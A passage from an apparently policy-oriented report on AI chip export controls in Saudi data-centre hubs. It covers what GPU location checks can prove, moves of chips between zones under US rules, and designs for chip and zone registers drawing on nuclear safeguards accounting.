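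Let s be the share of violations that leave the GPU in place. The chance that a violating GPU passes is

q = 0.98s + 0.10(1 − s)

and by Bayes' theorem, the chance of a violation after a pass is

0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95 × 0.98).

The table applies this to 10,000 GPUs, first with 60% of violations leaving the GPU in place and then with 10%.

| | GPUs (60% in place) | Passes | GPUs (10% in place) | Passes |
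|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 9,500 | 9,310 | 9,500 | 9,310 |
| Violation, GPU in place | 300 | 294 | 50 | 49 |
| Violation, GPU moved | 200 | 20 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,624 | 10,000 | 9,404 |
| Chance of violation | 5% | 3.3% | 5% | 1.0% |

Passing a location check lowers the chance of a violation from 5% to about 1.0% if most violations involve moving the GPU, but only to about 3.3% if 60% of violations leave the GPU in place.

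A better location check would hardly improve the second figure. Even if moved GPUs never passed, the chance of a violation after a pass would still be about 3.1%, because nearly all the remaining violations are ones a location check cannot detect. If BIS instead kept the imperfect check and added an audit of users that caught half of the in-place violations and made no false accusations, the chance would fall to about 1.8%.

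The result also depends on the customer's initial chance of violation. If that is 20%, and 60% of violations keep the GPU in place, a pass would lower the chance of violation to about 14%. Passes from all 1,152 GPUs in Hub A would not be 1,152 independent pieces of evidence about the operator's customers, because if the operator is renting the whole hall to a prohibited company, nearly every GPU will still pass.

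Nobody knows what share of violations leave chips in place, and location checks may increase that share. Companies that can no longer move chips without being caught have more reason to rent them where they are. Violations could still become less common overall, since some smugglers might give up, but passing a location check would reveal less about the violations that remained.

### What a failed or missing reply proves

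On the same invented figures, if 60% of violations left the GPU in place, 376 of the 10,000 GPUs would fail a check. Of these, 190 would be compliant, so a failed check would mean about a 49% chance of a violation. If only 10% of violations did, the chance would be about 68%. A failed check is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but too weak a basis for a penalty.

Repeating the check helps if the failures have unrelated causes. With a 2% failure rate, about 23 compliant GPUs in Hub A would fail in a typical round, but on average fewer than one of them would fail again in the next. In the example with 60% of violations in place, a second failure would raise the chance of a violation to about 98%. But a badly configured router could make the same compliant GPU fail every time, and repeating the test would add almost no evidence.

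Failures also differ in what they suggest:

- A slow reply with a valid signature shows that something with the right key is still answering, but leaves its location uncertain.
- An invalid signature suggests altered firmware, a revoked certificate or a device pretending to be the GPU. It could also be a software fault.
- No reply at all is consistent with theft, a power cut, a repair or a GPU still in its box.

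None of these proves that a GPU is in China. A fast reply to a landmark there could come much closer. If a landmark in Shanghai received a signed reply in 2 milliseconds, a device with the GPU's key would have to be within 300 km of it. A smuggler can avoid producing this evidence by delaying the replies or keeping the GPU offline, so verifiers will more often have to decide how to treat late or missing replies.

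Megaspeed's unopened boxes raised the same difficulty. Opening a box takes little effort, so an unexplained refusal to do so was a good reason for Nvidia to stop shipments, though it did not prove that any chips were missing. Avellar and Grunewald take a similar approach to chips that owners must send to a US embassy for inspection. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation or a site audit.

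One could go further and presume a violation until the operator proves otherwise. The Commerce Department does something similar in trade cases over goods that foreign companies allegedly subsidise or sell at unfairly low prices. If a company refuses to cooperate, the department can fill gaps in the evidence with facts unfavourable to that company, a practice called "Adverse Facts Available". The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) wrote to the department asking it to affirm this practice, because the department seemed, in recent cases, to be moving away from it. The same reasoning applies well to an operator that refuses to admit inspectors, since it could otherwise benefit from hiding evidence, but not to one that has failed to cooperate only because its cable broke.

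Private companies can shift the burden of proof without any finding of wrongdoing. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes Nvidia's new policy as making providers prove where their GPUs are. The Entity List has a comparable effect on Megaspeed, since BIS will presume that it should refuse any licence to supply the company.

The operator should probably have to explain a failed check, but BIS should still have to prove a violation. The operator can find out much more easily than BIS whether a GPU is broken, disconnected or gone. It could have a few days to restore the connection before it had to produce the GPU or a record of what happened to it. If it did neither, BIS could delay new shipments and demand an inspection. To impose a penalty, BIS should need more evidence than the missing reply, such as a shipping record, a false inventory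 or an inspection that found the rack empty.

In a hub, the operator may be unable to provide that explanation. State G's law might forbid it to release records about its tenants, or Saudi officials might have closed the building. It would be unfair to treat either as evidence that the operator had diverted the GPUs. BIS would still lack the evidence it needs to approve more GPUs, though. BIS could stop further shipments without deciding who was at fault, but it would have to decide that before fining the operator.

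## Movement of chips between zones in one country

Diversion between zones occurs when a chip stays in Saudi Arabia but its hub, operator or governing law changes to one that its authorisation does not cover. The EAR have no category with that name. Depending on the facts, BIS could treat the change as an unauthorised in-country transfer or a breach of a licence condition, or it might not object.

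### How closely an authorisation fixes the site

An ordinary licence can leave some freedom over where in a country the chips are kept. Under BIS's licensing rules, a licence covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application unless a condition narrows it. Nobody has to notify BIS if the main recipient's address changes within the same country. If Hub A's licence named only the operator and Saudi Arabia, the operator could arguably move its racks to another city without telling BIS. The rules also allow chips to pass between end users if the licence lists each by name and location, unless a condition restricts this.

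The validated end user scheme is much stricter. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) explains that a shipment must match the name and address in the data centre's entry. The 2024 text of BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lets the data centre's operator use the chips only at its own facility and move them within the country only to another of its authorised locations. The version in force in May 2026 kept that limit but allowed other moves with a separate authorisation. BIS amended this part of the regulations again in November 2026, so the details may have changed.

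### Five changes at Hub A

Suppose technicians move two of Hub A's 16 racks, with 144 GPUs between them, through the connecting door into Hub B, where the Saudi service provider takes them over. The end user has changed, so this is an in-country transfer, and the authorisation does not cover it. If Hub A's operator instead rented space in Hub B and kept running the racks for the same customers, the end user would stay the same, and the move would break US rules only if the authorisation restricted the racks to a specific site.

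Now suppose the two racks go to Jeddah, about 850 km away, where the same operator runs another hub under G's law and puts them to the same use. The move might be lawful under a licence with no site condition, but a validated end user could make it only if Jeddah were one of its authorised locations. A signal takes at least 5.7 milliseconds to get from Riyadh to Jeddah and back, so the GPUs could no longer reply to the Riyadh landmark in the usual 2.0 milliseconds. The delay check could therefore flag a lawful move to Jeddah after passing an unlawful one next door.

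If the racks move to an ordinary data centre in Riyadh run by a Saudi company, Saudi law replaces the law of guest state G, and the end user changes. BIS might find the new building easier to inspect because no guest state has to consent. But BIS has not vetted the company, and the transfer still needs BIS authorisation.

Replacing Hub A's operator with another company is also an in-country transfer, even if the GPUs stay where they are, because BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* requires only a change of end use or end user. BIS's 2015 *Guidance on reexports* could mislead exporters because it describes a "shipment, transmission, or release" from one person to another, and a company that takes over a data hall has not obviously been shipped anything. The regulation is newer and prevails over the guidance.

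A sale of the operator's shares is harder to classify. The company named in the authorisation would still be using the GPUs, so the sale would not clearly be an in-country transfer. However, BIS treats a change in the ownership of a party named on a licence as material and calls for a new application.

Finally, if G's agreement with Saudi Arabia ended, Hub A's privileges would continue for whatever period the agreement set, according to Al Tamimi & Company. After that, Hub A would presumably become an ordinary Saudi data centre with the same operator and customers. The definition of an in-country transfer does not cover this change. The operator might still be in breach if its authorisation depended on G's law or on a promise from G to admit inspectors.

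| Change | Country changed? | Governing law changed? | Position under US rules | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racks go to Hub B | No | Yes, from G's to H's | Unauthorised in-country transfer | Inspection, seal or camera |
| Two racks go to the operator's hub in Jeddah | No | No | No in-country transfer, but a breach if the authorisation fixes the site | Delay check |
| Two racks go to an ordinary Riyadh data centre | No | Yes, from G's to Saudi | Unauthorised in-country transfer | Inspection, seal or camera |
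| A new operator takes over Hub A | No | No | Unauthorised in-country transfer | Contracts and Saudi approvals |
| G's agreement ends | No | Yes, from G's to Saudi | No in-country transfer, but possibly a breach of conditions | Notice from either government |

An unauthorised move can also create liability for people who had no part in it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) highlights General Prohibition 10, which forbids using, storing, financing, transporting or servicing an item with knowledge that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred. With such knowledge, Hub B's service provider could commit its own violation by running the two racks, and a repair contractor could do so by servicing them. The prohibition's wording would also cover moving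 the racks back to Hub A, so an operator that discovered the mistake should ask BIS before correcting it.

The move could also matter for remote access. If the 144 GPUs were H100s, they would add about 2.3 million units of processing performance to Hub B, nearly a fifth of the 12 million threshold. Blackwell chips would add more than a third. Customers from state H can have Chinese parent companies, and if Hub B was already providing them with almost the threshold amount, two more racks could take it over. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty to obtain a licence on the data centre's owner or operator, or on another party making the transfer. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing for such customers separate.

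### Changes with no movement to detect

A delay check depends on distance, route and processing time, and attestation depends on the chip's key and firmware. None of these need change if a new operator takes over Hub A on 1 July or if G's agreement lapses that day.

More precise equipment would not detect a change of operator. Network timing is too coarse to distinguish Hub A from Hub B, and a better instrument could in principle fix that. But even an instrument that located a GPU to the nearest millimetre would give the same position on 30 June, under the old operator, as on 1 July, under the new one. The readings might change if the new operator switched internet provider or installed a different driver. The old operator could have done the same on any day of the year, so the change would be very weak evidence of who was in charge.

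The evidence has to come from people and documents. Saudi officials should know about a new operator, because Reed Smith reports that an Extended Hub requires an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authority as well as one with the guest state. Both governments would know if their own agreement had ended. Neither government has an obvious duty to tell BIS, unless BIS makes that a condition of approving the chips.

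According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the answers in a licence application count as continuing representations of the facts. Applicants must promptly report any material change, even after BIS has granted the licence. Losing a guest state that had promised access for inspectors would probably count as a material change. But the applicant may be an exporter in California that doesn't know what has happened in Riyadh.

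Under the 2024 rules, the twice-yearly reports from validated data centres must also list customers and describe their use. A customer who arrived on 1 July might first appear in the report due on 15 January, more than six months later. If the operator had changed, BIS would rely on the new company to file a report under an authorisation it did not hold.

### Checks inside the building

Moving two racks through a door is easier to detect than a change of operator, but detecting it requires equipment in the building. A timing device in Hub A could provide continuous evidence of whether the GPUs are still in that hall, since moving a GPU thirty metres farther away would add about 0.2 microseconds to the signal's round trip. Signing takes much longer than 0.2 microseconds, so the racks would probably need a separate timing circuit tied to the GPUs' keys.

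Seals are a cheaper way to detect movement between zones. The Saudi draft, as Clyde & Co describes it, requires a hub in a shared data centre to be physically isolated, so there should be little reason to move a rack through a connecting door. A numbered seal on that door, and another fixing each rack to the floor, would reveal a move but not when it happened. An electronic seal could record the time, but the operator might still say the door was opened for a fire drill.

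Network attachment records show which servers connect to which switches. If two racks disappeared from Hub A's switches one night and GPUs with the same keys appeared on Hub B's the next morning, an auditor would have good evidence of a move. But the operators keep these records and could alter them. They could also move the racks and keep them attached to Hub A's network by running a cable through the wall.

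O'Gara and colleagues discuss a more secure method of checking connections, in which chips encrypt the links between them so that a verifier can tell which chips form a cluster. This could also limit how many chips someone connects. The method would help detect a large unauthorised cluster, but it would not detect 72 GPUs moving together to the other side of the wall, because they would still form the same cluster. It would also have to work with many different chip designs and network layouts.

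Cameras can photograph what moved and record when. For this they need to cover only the connecting door and the loading bay, not every rack, which might make them more acceptable to G. The laser scanners that Avellar and Grunewald suggest could also raise an alarm if anything crossed the boundary between the two hubs. The auditor could then compare the footage with the rack map and the operator's equipment database.

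Electricity meters would also be useful if each hall had its own. Two 135-kilowatt racks account for an eighth of Hub A's computing load, so moving them would take up to 270 kilowatts off one meter and add it to the other. But demand also varies with the GPUs' workload, and an operator could replace the missing load with heaters, although running them for a year would be expensive.

An inspector who counts 14 racks instead of 16 can tell that two are missing without attesting any GPUs. If the operator has filled the gaps with replicas, the inspector could attest 20 GPUs chosen at random from the list of 1,152, and that sample would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of the 144 missing GPUs. Testing one GPU in each rack is better, since it takes only 16 tests and would expose both replicas.

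These tools improve the evidence about which hall a GPU is in but add almost none about who has the right to run it. A camera might show unfamiliar staff in Hub A, but a new maintenance contractor's staff would look much the same as a new operator's.

### Comparison with free-trade zones

No hub has opened under the Saudi draft, so there are no cases of diversion between hubs to study. The closest comparison is free-trade zones, where a state relaxes customs or company rules to attract business.

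When chips are sold through an intermediary, they can end up somewhere other than the destination on the paperwork. A supplier that relies on a distributor's statement about the end user has this weakness in a Riyadh hub as well as in a free zone. If G's privileges keep Saudi inspectors out of Hub A, a false statement could also go unnoticed for longer.

The comparison with free zones is weaker on movement. A country-level location check could detect chips that a free-zone distributor sent on to another country, once they were online there, but not chips moved between two halls in Riyadh. Free zones also tend to relax customs controls, whereas the published commentaries on the Saudi draft describe no customs exemption for hubs. Saudi customs should therefore still have a record of a rack entering or leaving the kingdom, though not of one moving between halls.

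### Whether a move between hubs does any harm

Moves between hubs are arguably harmless if the chips never reach a prohibited user. The United States restricts these chips mainly to keep them from certain countries, companies and uses, and having two racks serve law-abiding customers in Hub B does not undermine that purpose. BIS's rules partly support this view, since they let a recipient change its address within a country without notice and let approved end users pass chips among themselves.

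But BIS approves an end user partly because of how it will protect the chips at a particular site. Before validating a data centre, BIS considers the operator's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse and its agreement to on-site reviews. Export Compliance Daily reported in 2024 that the conditions for validation could include new physical and logical security, blocking access for certain people, and limits on the computing power supplied to entities of concern. Hub B's service provider has agreed to none of this, so although its current customers may be harmless, BIS has no commitment that the provider will screen new ones.

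Morgan Lewis notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 lists an unknown installation address as a warning sign for exporters and recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips. Hub A has about 2.2 megawatts. If a 20-megawatt building contained nine such hubs and exporters assessed each one separately, none would reach the threshold. An operator could then assemble a large cluster by moving racks between halls.

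The operator could not defend itself by showing that the new user was harmless. Morgan Lewis explains that some export controls impose strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing it. Good intentions would matter more to the penalty. BIS would have reason to treat an operator that reported a mistaken move within a day much more leniently than one that put replicas in the empty spaces.

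Operators that expect to move chips would be sensible to get approval for both sites at the start. A licence could list the operators of Hub A and Hub B by name and location and impose the same security and inspection conditions on each. Moving two racks between the hubs would then be lawful. BIS would be less certain which hall held a given GPU, but it would already have vetted both operators and secured the right to inspect both halls.

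## What registers of chips and zones would record

A location check on a GPU in Hub A's ninth rack gives a verifier a key, a time and a circle with a radius of 225 km. To draw a legal conclusion from it, an official has to look up which GPU has that key, which US authorisation covers that GPU and which hall it should be in, as well as who ran that hall on the day of the check and under whose law. Even a reading accurate to a metre would give only a pair of coordinates. The official would still need a floor plan to confirm that they fall inside Hub A, and a copy of the agreement between Saudi Arabia and G to confirm that the agreement was in force.

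Parts of this information already exist, but Nvidia, BIS, the operator and two governments each hold different pieces.

### Existing inventory duties

Validated data centres have the strictest duties. Under the rules in force in May 2026, they had to report to BIS every January and July what eligible items they had in stock and when those items had arrived. An ordinary licence might not require an inventory, so whether the operator of Hub A has to count its GPUs might depend on the kind of authorisation it holds.

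The reporting rule does not mention serial numbers, so a count of each model might satisfy it. In January 2025, BIS's Diffusion Rule also removed or narrowed some of the more useful reporting requirements. The October 2024 text had required data centres to report who received the items and how they were using their computing power, and had required every validated data centre to list its customers. The later text dropped the first requirement and kept the second only for "national" validated end users, whose status covers a single country. BIS has since rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, so the 2024 wording may apply again.

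Applicants for validated status have to disclose more. The November 2024 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires them to give the address where the chips will be used, identify their owners and joint ventures, and describe each site's physical security and its rules on which employees may enter. They must also list current and potential customers, unless a "legal prohibition" or another exceptional circumstance prevents it. Hub A's operator could rely on that exception if G's law protected subscribers' names. Applicants do not have to state whose law governs the site, and a street address would not distinguish Hub A from Hub B.

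The most detailed accounting duties are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Validated data centres must account for their chips facility by facility every February and August, including any lost, damaged, moved or resold. They must also maintain a chain of custody during shipping, check the chips on arrival, report any theft or tampering within 30 days and keep their records for five years. BIS introduced these duties in the Diffusion Rule too. They were still in the regulations in August 2026, but BIS may have removed them in the November changes. Even if it did, they would be a good starting point for a chip register.

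### Proposals for a chip register

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS would use it to choose chips at random for return to a US embassy, and to compare reports from different companies. If two data centres reported the same serial number, at least one of them would have a replica or a mistake in its records. Ideally the register would include chips that companies reexported from third countries, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would cooperate.

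Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip. Cotton's Senate bill, S. 1705, introduced in May 2025, included the same power, but only companies with a licence or other authorisation would have had to supply the information. Under the June wording, Commerce could demand it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, oversight or physical security.

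"Physical security" could include a Saudi company that guards Hub A's entrance. Commerce might find it hard to enforce a demand for information against that company in Riyadh, but it could ask for the information before approving the next shipment.

The amendment does not define "location", which could mean a country, an address or a hall. It also mentions only the current end user. An investigator who wanted to know who had a GPU last June would need the earlier entries.

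### Saudi records of data centres and hubs

Lawyers' summaries of the draft Global AI Hub Law do not mention a register of hubs, though a summary could easily omit one. In practice, somebody would need a list. Al Tamimi & Company describes a "competent authority" that would coordinate the agreements with guest states and oversee compliance. CMS says the Council of Ministers would choose this authority, which might be CST or the Saudi data and AI authority.

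Providers in Saudi Arabia must already register each data centre with CST and renew the registration every three years, according to Pinsent Masons' *New regulations reflect Saudi Arabia's push to build regional data centre hub*. CST could add hubs to those records, but it would have to register halls separately and update the entries much more often, because a Virtual Hub could end on 120 days' notice, long before its next renewal.

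### Fields in the chip register

A workable design would have one register for chips and another for zones, linked by a code for each zone. Governing law would go in the zone register because it is a property of the hall. If every GPU had its own entry for governing law, someone would have to correct 1,152 entries when G's agreement ended, instead of one in the zone register.

| Field in the chip register | Reason for including it |
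|---|---|
| Device identity certificate | Matches a signed reply to one GPU, even after a firmware update |
| Serial number on the board | Gives an inspector something visible to check |
| Rack and zone code | Records the declared position and links to the zone register |
| Owner | Identifies who could sell the GPU |
| Operator | Identifies the end user, for comparison with the authorisation |
| Authorisation number and conditions | Sets out which users, sites and uses are lawful |
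| Last verified region and time, with the method | Separates evidence from what the operator has declared |
| Repairs, transfers and disposal | Explains where a missing GPU went and what replaced it |

A register needs separate fields for owner and operator because a bank or leasing company may own GPUs that it never uses. If the operator stopped paying, the owner could repossess the GPUs and look for a buyer, who might need a new authorisation.

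The method of verification matters because "verified location" can mean very different things. A reply to the Riyadh landmark shows that a device with the GPU's key is within 225 km of it, while an inspector who has attested the GPU in the ninth rack can name the hall. If the register recorded both as "verified", an official could mistake the landmark's result for proof that the GPU was in Hub A.

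The register should store authorisation conditions in a form that software can compare with the other fields, such as a list of permitted operators and zone codes. A scanned licence would preserve the exact wording, but someone would have to read it each time a GPU moved. The register should also keep old entries when new ones are added, so that an investigator can reconstruct a GPU's history.

This design leaves out the tenants who rent the GPUs. A cloud company may reassign a GPU several times a day, and tenants' names are probably the most sensitive information it has. The operator could keep the tenant records and let an auditor examine them. BIS would then need both the audit and the register to judge end use.

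### Fields in the zone register

In the Riyadh example, the zone register might contain these entries. The dates and access terms are invented.

| Field | Reason for including it | Hub A | Hub B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed boundary | Shows which racks are inside | Hall 1, ground floor | Hall 2, ground floor |
| Hub type | Determines what foreign law covers | Extended | Virtual |
| Host state | Identifies whose territory it is | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
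| Guest state | Identifies whose law applies | G | H, for content |
| Agreement dates | Show which law applied on a given day | January 2028 to December 2037 | Approved from January 2028, no end date |
| Operator | Can be compared with the chip register | Hub A's operator | Saudi service provider |
| Who controls entry | Affects how far to trust evidence from inside | Operator, or Saudi Arabia in an emergency | Service provider |
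| Who may inspect | Shows how someone could follow up a failed check | BIS, with consent from G and Saudi Arabia | Saudi authorities |

The survey needs to record floors as well as walls, because two halls, one above the other, can have the same latitude and longitude but be under different foreign laws. It should also mark every door and loading bay, since someone could move a rack out through them.

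Agreement dates should include the end of any transitional period. For instance, if Saudi Arabia gave notice on 1 March that it was terminating Hub B, the foreign regime might continue until 29 June. The end date of any US–Saudi arrangement could matter too, because under Supplement No. 10, BIS could revoke a national validated end user's status if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

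A register needs separate fields for who can open a hall and who has the right to inspect it for BIS. People who can open a hall often lack that right, and BIS's inspectors may have it but be unable to get in. For a Virtual Hub, the guest-state field may need to list several states, because customers in the same hall can come from different countries.

### Entries before and after a move

Suppose technicians move racks 9 and 10 from Hub A to Hub B on the night of 10 March. This is the chip register's entry for one of the 144 GPUs in those racks, with invented identifiers.

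| Field | Before the move | After, if the operator reports it | After, if nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Ends in 7F3A | Ends in 7F3A | Ends in 7F3A |
| Serial number | Ends in 0417 | Ends in 0417 | Ends in 0417 |
| Rack | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Declared zone | Hub A | Hub B | Hub A |
| Declared operator | Hub A's operator | Hub B's service provider | Hub A's operator |
| Authorisation allows | Hub A's operator, in Hub A | Hub A's operator, in Hub A | Hub A's operator, in Hub A |
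| Latest delay check | Within 225 km of Riyadh landmark | Within 225 km of Riyadh landmark | Within 225 km of Riyadh landmark |
| Latest check of the hall | Present in Hub A on 3 March | Present in Hub A on 3 March | Present in Hub A on 3 March |

Software could flag a GPU for investigation if any of these conditions held:

1. The authorisation does not allow the declared zone or operator.
2. The operator in the chip register differs from the one in the zone register.
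3. The latest check of the hall did not find the GPU in its declared zone.
4. The latest check of the hall is more than 30 days old.
5. The authorisation, or the hub's agreement, has expired.

If the operator reports the move, the software flags all 144 GPUs under the first condition. Entering a planned move in advance would be even better, because the software could then warn the operator before anyone unplugged a rack.

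If nobody reports the move, the register still lists the GPUs in Hub A, and every delay check still passes. The software flags nothing until 3 April, when the last check of the hall is more than 30 days old. If an inspector then visits and finds 14 racks instead of 16, they can enter the result, and the third condition applies. The registers alone therefore cannot reveal a secret move, but they can show when the evidence about a hall is too old to rely on.

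An investigator could find the GPUs faster by searching Hub B's network records for their device certificates. Without a chip register, the investigator would not know which certificates to look for.

### Nuclear accounting as a precedent

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has used similar records for about 50 years. Its model safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, is for states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, a state accepts safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

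That wording allows for cases where territory, jurisdiction and control belong to different states. If G ran a research reactor near Riyadh, the fuel would be on Saudi territory but arguably under G's control, so both states might have to account for it. The zone register separately records the host state, the guest state and whoever controls entry for the same reason.

INFCIRC/153 divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all the material that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, determine how much is inside. A data hall would meet both requirements for chips fairly easily, since it has only a few doors large enough for a rack and its GPUs can be counted.

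When material enters or leaves an area, the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report. It identifies the batch, the date and, where appropriate, the areas the material left and entered. After the operator has taken a physical inventory, the state also sends a report comparing the records with what was there. For GPUs, the calculation would be

book stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

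and the difference between the book stock and the number counted would need an explanation. Suppose Hub B had 720 GPUs of its own before the unreported move.

| | Hub A | Hub B | Both hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,152 | 720 | 1,872 |
| Reported arrivals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported departures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book stock | 1,152 | 720 | 1,872 |
| GPUs counted | 1,008 | 864 | 1,872 |
| Book stock minus count | 144 | −144 | 0 |

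A register that listed Saudi Arabia as a single area would show no discrepancy, because the national total is still 1,872. The authorities would have to treat each hall as a separate area to see that 144 GPUs had moved.

Nuclear reporting deadlines would be too slow for a chip register. States have until 30 days after the end of the month in which a change happens to report it, so a move on 10 March could go unreported until 30 April. A validated data centre's next inventory report would be due even later, on 15 July. Under the EAR, the operator needs authorisation before an in-country transfer, which is a good reason to require advance notice.

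Chips are easier to account for than most nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium often come as powders or liquids, and measurement errors can leave a small difference between the records and the stock even when nobody has taken anything. GPUs can be counted individually and have their own keys, so the records should match the stock exactly. A chip register could also start from a nearly complete list of what exists. O'Gara and colleagues point out that only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, and those companies know what they have shipped.

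The comparison with uranium fails because chips, unlike uranium, can be used remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent GPUs in Hub A without changing the count. The books could therefore balance perfectly despite a serious breach of US rules on remote access.

The legal basis also differs, as it does with chemical weapons inspections. Saudi Arabia and G would have no treaty duty to show BIS their records unless they accepted one in return for chips. They might reasonably ask what the United States would disclose to them.

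### Who should keep the records

No single body has both the information to fill in every field and a strong reason to report accurately.

| Possible keeper | Access | Incentives | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licences and export filings, but enters the halls only by consent | Wants to find violations, but has few staff | US law restricts publication, but G may not want BIS to have the data |
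| Nvidia | Keys, serial numbers and some repair records | Wants to avoid penalties and keep selling chips | Would learn a great deal about its customers |
| Saudi Arabia | Hub approvals and customs records | Wants more chips, but also more hubs | Might learn what it had promised G not to inspect |
| State G | Its agreement and perhaps the operator's records | Wants chips, but may protect its operator | Likely to protect subscribers' data |
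| Accredited auditor | Whatever the operator and both states allow | Needs a good reputation, but also needs clients | Can report a result without passing on the records |

BIS should probably keep the chip register, because it decides what each authorisation permits. Nvidia could enter each GPU's certificate and serial number before the GPU left the factory, and the operator could add the GPU's rack, repairs and planned moves. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. They suggest that BIS build an online platform where companies upload documents and AI models do much of the review.

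Nvidia could probably run the whole chip register more cheaply, since it already tracks many GPUs through Fleet Intelligence. But it would hold the main evidence about whether its own customers had broken the rules. Other chipmakers would also be reluctant to send their sales data to a competitor.

The Saudi competent authority and G are better placed to keep the zone register, because they know what they have agreed. Both should sign each entry for a Private or Extended Hub. If Saudi Arabia recorded that the agreement had ended on 1 July and G disputed it, the register should show both positions. BIS could then stop shipments until the two governments had settled the dispute. For a Virtual Hub there may be no treaty with the guest state, so Saudi Arabia might have to keep the entry on its own.

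An auditor could compare the registers with each other and with what is in the halls. But if the operator paid the auditor directly, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor and charging the operator for the work.

### Confidentiality, espionage and false entries

Companies could object that a chip register would reveal how much computing power they have and where they plan to expand. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that hardware checks could threaten trade secrets and enable surveillance, and call for limits on who may see the information and how they may act on it.

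The June amendment would partly protect the chip record by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which keeps licence information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This should prevent a competitor from obtaining the register through a freedom-of-information request. It would do less to reassure G, whose concern might be the US government itself.

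Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, without taking it away. It can also ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out instead of examining the process itself. For Hub A, inspectors could similarly study the floor plan in Riyadh and count the racks that pass through the doors.

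The risk of espionage is harder to remove. A complete list of advanced chips, with their exact halls and details of who controls the doors, would help a thief, a saboteur or an army choosing targets. Keeping the registers on separate systems would limit the damage from a single breach, because someone who stole the chip register would see only zone codes. But an official with access to both registers could still combine them.

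Operators could also keep their detailed rack maps and give BIS only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one. Every night, Hub A's operator would combine its rack map with a long random number, compute a hash of the two and send it to BIS. BIS could not work out the map from the hash. At a later inspection, the operator would show BIS the map and the random number, and BIS would compute the hash again. If the two hashes matched, the operator could not have rewritten the map since that night. But the map might have been false from the beginning, so someone would still have to inspect the racks.

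False entries are perhaps the most serious objection, because an operator willing to divert GPUs will also be willing to lie about them. The best protection is to collect the same fact from people with different interests. Nvidia could record a GPU's shipment, Saudi customs its arrival, and the operator its installation. A transfer between hubs could remain open in the register until both operators had confirmed it. Hub A's operator and Hub B's service provider could still agree on a false story, so random inspections would also be necessary.

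Staff would also make honest mistakes when entering serial numbers. If they mistyped one in 200, Hub A's records would start with about six errors, and investigators could waste days on GPUs that had never moved. Reading the certificates automatically and scanning the labels would prevent most of these errors.

A register can help enforcement even if some entries are false, because the EAR prohibit false statements to BIS. If Hub A's operator signs an entry on 1 April stating that all 1,152 GPUs are in the hall, and an inspector counts 1,008 the next day, BIS could question the operator about the signed statement as well as the 144 missing GPUs.
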